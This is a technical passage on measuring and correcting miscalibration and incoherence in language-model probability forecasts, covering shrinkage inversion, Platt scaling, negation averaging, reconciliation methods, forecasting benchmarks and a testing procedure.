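If all answers shrink toward 0.5 by the same rule, a user can estimate d as the average of Z3 to Z6 and recover the underlying probability from an answer p:

**θ = (p − d)/(1 − 2d)**

With d = 0.1, inverting an answer of 0.18 gives 0.10, and inverting an answer of 0.66 gives 0.70. But the inversion divides by 0.8, which also makes the noise 25% larger, so it can increase the error of a noisy answer.

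Suppose the underlying probabilities are correct, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. The answers shrink toward 0.5 with d = 0.1, so b is 0.8. The noise in each answer has a variance of 0.0064, which inversion raises to 0.01. The average of K answers has an expected squared error of 0.0064/K + 0.0016, where the second term comes from shrinkage. Inversion removes that term, so the expected squared error becomes 0.01/K.

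| Independent answers averaged | Squared error, still shrunken | Squared error, inverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0080 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.0022 | 0.0010 |

Inversion starts to pay at three answers. In general, it pays when

K > [(1 − d)/d] × s²/W

where s² is the variance of repeated answers to one question and W is the average squared distance of the model's noise-free answers from 0.5. To estimate W, a user can take the averaged answers, calculate their mean squared distance from 0.5, and subtract s²/K. In the example, the threshold is 9 × 0.0064/0.0256, or 2.25. If the events had a mean probability of 0.3 instead, W would double and two answers would be enough. If the repeats had a correlation of 0.5, they could never be worth 2.25 independent answers, so inversion would never pay.

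In this example, b = 0.8 is the best scaling for a single answer, which is consistent with the Bayesian sampler. A user who averages ten answers has more evidence than the judge had for any one of them, so the same shrinkage is too strong for the average. The arithmetic is the same if reading errors cause the shrinkage, so a user can decide whether to invert it without knowing which account is right.

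The choice between the two accounts matters when the settings change. If longer reasoning lets a language model consider more cases, the Bayesian sampler predicts a smaller d. With β = 1, going from 10 cases to 20 lowers d from 0.083 to 0.045, so a correction estimated at the shorter setting would overshoot at the longer one. The noise model predicts no change in d unless reading errors become rarer.

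Inversion can make a forecast worse if the diagnosis is wrong. A model that adds 0.1 to every answer has the same average Z3 as one that shrinks with d = 0.1. If its underlying probability is 0.5, it answers 0.6, and the formula moves that further from 0.5, to 0.625. Checking complementarity first avoids this mistake. If both kinds of error are present, a user can estimate a and b separately and calculate (p − a)/b.

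Impossible results are another warning. With the d of 0.14 implied by Jev's single-label answers, the formula turns its lowest answer, 0.01, into −0.18.

### Do models hedge toward 0.5?

Alur and colleagues describe models that give a forecast of 0.6 when the true probability is about 0.85, or 0.95 when the outcome is certain. They suspect that training on human ratings makes the forecasts too cautious. They correct for this with Platt scaling, which here means multiplying the log-odds of a forecast by a constant. They used √3, or about 1.73, which they took from earlier work on combining forecasts. This turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. Unlike the inversion formula, it never produces a value below 0 or above 1.

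Platt scaling lowered the Brier score of their ten-forecast average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. However, when Yuan and colleagues applied the same constant to single GPT-5.1 forecasts on later ForecastBench questions, the score got 1.7% worse. Noise could explain the difference, because moving a single forecast further from 50% also magnifies its random error. GPT-5.1 may also hedge less, and its prompt included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence.

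The gain from stretching an average doesn't prove that the individual forecasts hedge, because the average of calibrated forecasts can still be too close to the middle. Human forecasts also benefited from stretching. Alur and colleagues found that the best constant for the superforecasters' predictions was 1.72, almost the same as the one they had used for their own system. The best constant for their system was 2.27, which suggests some extra caution.

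Other results suggest that forecasts should not always be stretched away from 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's Kalshi forecasts were already too extreme, so stretching them would have made them worse. GPT-5's election answers ruled out any appreciable uniform shrinkage under the conditions of that test. Some models hedge in some settings, so a user should estimate the correction for the particular system and questions.

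A correction may be weaker when it is estimated on questions from a different benchmark. Alur and colleagues got a score of 0.1071 when they fitted Platt scaling to other questions from the same benchmark, but 0.1104 when they fitted it to an older one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a more flexible version, which fits both a multiplier and a constant shift in log-odds to resolved questions. The shift can correct a lean toward "yes" or "no", and a further adjustment for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources allows for a different lean in each. According to the paper, its tests of the correction may be optimistic, because forecasts of the same underlying question at other dates could remain in the data used for fitting.

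Such corrections cannot fix a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5. If the true probability is 0.4 and the model answers 0.6, stretching moves the answer to 0.67 and nearly doubles its squared error relative to the true probability, from 0.04 to 0.07.

### Varying the form of the question

A lean toward "yes" raises the answers to a question and its opposite. A user can cancel it by asking both and averaging the first answer with one minus the second:

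combined answer = [P(X) + 1 − P(not X)]/2

If both answers are 0.1 too high, the errors cancel exactly. Shrinkage does not cancel, because it moves both terms in the same direction.

When the bias differs between a question and its negated form, combining the two can either reduce or increase the average error. Based on the published averages, combining them would reduce Jev's average error on a label from +0.047 to +0.020 and change the error for Qwen3.8-27B's answer tokens from −0.095 to +0.037. But the error for Qwen's stated numbers would get worse, from +0.009 to about −0.02, because most of their bias was in the negated question. Users should therefore compare the two forms on questions with known answers or known average probabilities before relying on the combination.

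Forecasts on negated questions can also be less accurate. A coherent forecaster would have the same Brier score on an event and its opposite. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, however, GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. Weighting the two forecasts equally may therefore not be best.

Mixing question formats can also distort comparisons between forecasts. Jev's yes/no answers differed from its answers to a list of options by 0.09 on average. If a user ranks ten projects by their chance of success using probabilities from both formats, that difference could determine the ranking. Using one format throughout at least applies the same distortion to similar questions. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive, listing them all in a single question also makes it easier to keep their probabilities coherent.

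### Reconciling answers that conflict

When the errors differ from item to item, a user can adjust each set of answers to make it coherent. Paleka and colleagues did this by arbitrage, choosing the coherent probabilities that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the original answers. For two wordings of one question, this means averaging the log-odds. They also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four levels deep.

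With GPT-4o-mini, four levels of adjustment between questions and their negations reduced the share of complementarity failures from 43% to 9%. But the share of answers to "and" questions that fell outside their possible limits rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Less accurate answers to the negated questions could explain this. The model might also have leaned toward "no", which would have helped its score because few of the events happened.

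Adjusting for rewordings improved the score to 0.175, and one round of adjustment using the law of total probability gave 0.172. Three more rounds did not improve it further, and accuracy did not improve reliably overall. The full set of checks would take 49 calls per question, and a second level would take 49 times as many.

Asking related questions together takes less computation, and it removed almost all of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's answers about stocks. Andrews and Sarkar found that pairing each event with its opposite also reduced the arbitrage profit, but pairing loosely related events increased it. When questions were asked separately, naming the company or adding a news headline made the answers less coherent. When questions appear together, a model can use arithmetic to make its answers consistent, so more coherent answers are not necessarily more accurate.

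Yuan and colleagues compared several remedies on the same GPT-5.1 forecasts. Their trained reconciler takes as input the forecasts for a group of related questions and the reasoning behind each forecast. The table shows changes relative to single forecasts, with violations of complementarity and partitions combined.

| Remedy | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply log-odds by √3 | +1.7% | +28% |
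| Move to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without a training penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| The same, given ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Training the reconciler without a penalty for incoherence left its accuracy about the same, and so did replacing the related questions with repeats. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The reconciler therefore seems to improve forecasts mainly by comparing the evidence behind them. However, its advantage over a plain average of ten runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

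Results from AIA Forecaster fit this explanation. When a model read ten forecasts and gave its own final number, its Brier score was 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 of a plain average. It also tended to give outliers too much weight. A supervisor that searched for facts to settle disagreements, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident, scored 0.1125.

Breaking a question into parts does not reliably improve a model's forecast. In Potash's tests, the value calculated from a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model. Giving the model better inputs looks more promising. The average residual was at most 0.055 in log-odds for every model on simple items that gave every probability as a number, but it reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 on claims with several parts described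 in words.

When a large residual remains, a user can look for the specific mistake. DeepSeek's error about the batteries came from not accounting for which production line they belonged to, and averaging or stretching its estimates would not have revealed that.

### How well models forecast now

The best systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a similar assessment.

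These results do not establish where the remaining errors come from. In the earlier example, shrinkage with d = 0.1 adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, and so does unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, so scores alone could not distinguish them. A team forecast also masks noise that differs between its members, so a good team score is weak evidence of how far to trust one answer from one model.

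Adding more forecasters does not always help either. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the ten best almost tied with them. Averaging cancels errors that differ between forecasters, but it also gives weight to forecasters whose errors are larger or shared.

### Judgments built from other judgments

Persistent errors matter more in systems that combine many probabilities. One example is Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero for an AI that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. As Potash describes it, a component called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can do this directly or by using explanations of the evidence proposed by another component, the Explainer. In the second case, the Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is and how likely the statement would be if that explanation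 were true. The answer is the average of the statement's probabilities under each explanation, weighted by how likely each explanation is, following the law of total probability.

Sampling more explanations reduces the error from having considered too few, but it does not correct the Predictor's judgments. If its two conditional probabilities for the textile plant are both 0.05 too high, the weighted average is 0.357 instead of 0.307, however many times the system samples the two explanations. Errors that differ between explanations can partly cancel. With 25 equally likely explanations and independent errors of 0.05, the typical error of the average is 0.01, but with two or three explanations, little of the error cancels.

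A bias too small to matter in one forecast can also compound when a system multiplies probabilities. Suppose a conclusion requires ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of being right given the earlier ones. The conclusion has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. Shrinkage with d = 0.05 lowers each step's probability to 0.905 and the product to 0.37. Unbiased, independent noise in the steps would leave the average product at 0.60.

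The models that Potash tested were not trained for this role, so their persistent residuals do not show that Scientist AI would fail. LawZero's training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities, and its minimum is the correct Bayesian answer. If training reaches that minimum, the model will not give coherent but uninformative answers. Whether training gets close enough is an empirical question. The direct and calculated answers would need to agree, but agreement would not be sufficient evidence, because both could contain the same error.

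### A procedure for checking a model

A user who relies on a model for many similar forecasts can test it before any outcomes are known.

1. Choose about 30 pairs of related events that resemble the real questions, including some rare and some common ones. Keep the model version, reasoning setting, readout and answer format fixed.

2. For each pair, ask six questions: how likely is A, not A, B, B without A, A and B, and A or B. Spell out that "or" includes both. These answers give complementarity, Z1, Z3 and Z6.

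3. Write three wordings of each question that differ in more than their opening words, and ask each wording three times. Use a new session every time, so that no answer can depend on another. This takes 1,620 calls. Potash's runs of 1,590 prompts cost between about $4 and $70 per model.

4. Compare the variation within wordings with the variation between them. If repeats of one wording are nearly identical, use future calls for new wordings or separate searches instead.

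5. Calculate each identity separately for the three wordings, then average the three values for each pair. Their variance divided by three estimates the noise left in that average. If the averages differ between pairs by more than this noise can explain, the incoherence is partly specific to items.

With 30 pairs, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting an average Z3 of 0.05 if the pair averages have a standard deviation of at most 0.10. The next table shows what each result justifies.

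| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| All identities average near zero, and pairs differ only by the remaining noise | Average five to ten independent answers, with no further correction |
| Complementarity is off in the same direction for most pairs | Ask each question and its opposite, combine them, and test again |
| Complementarity holds, and Z3 and Z6 are equal and positive for nearly every pair | Estimate d, and invert if there are enough independent answers |
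| The same, but Z3 and Z6 are negative | The answers are too extreme, so use the same formula with a negative d |
| Deviations differ between pairs by more than the noise | Apply no fixed correction, and check related questions for each important forecast |

When more than one row applies, it is best to deal with the lean first, because it distorts the estimate of d. A user should also set aside some pairs and check whether the correction brings their identities closer to zero.

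For an important forecast, the user can compare the model's direct answer with the value implied by its answers to two or three related questions. If the two differ by more than the measured noise can explain, the next step is to read the reasoning and check the facts on which the answers disagree. If that does not explain the gap, the forecast should carry a warning or go to a person for review.

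None of these results shows that the forecasts are accurate. Once a few hundred questions have resolved, the user can compare Brier scores with and without the correction, on questions that weren't used to estimate it. If coherent answers are still too extreme or too cautious, Platt scaling fitted to the outcomes can adjust them. A new model version or reasoning setting may have different errors, so the user should repeat the test before reusing any correction.
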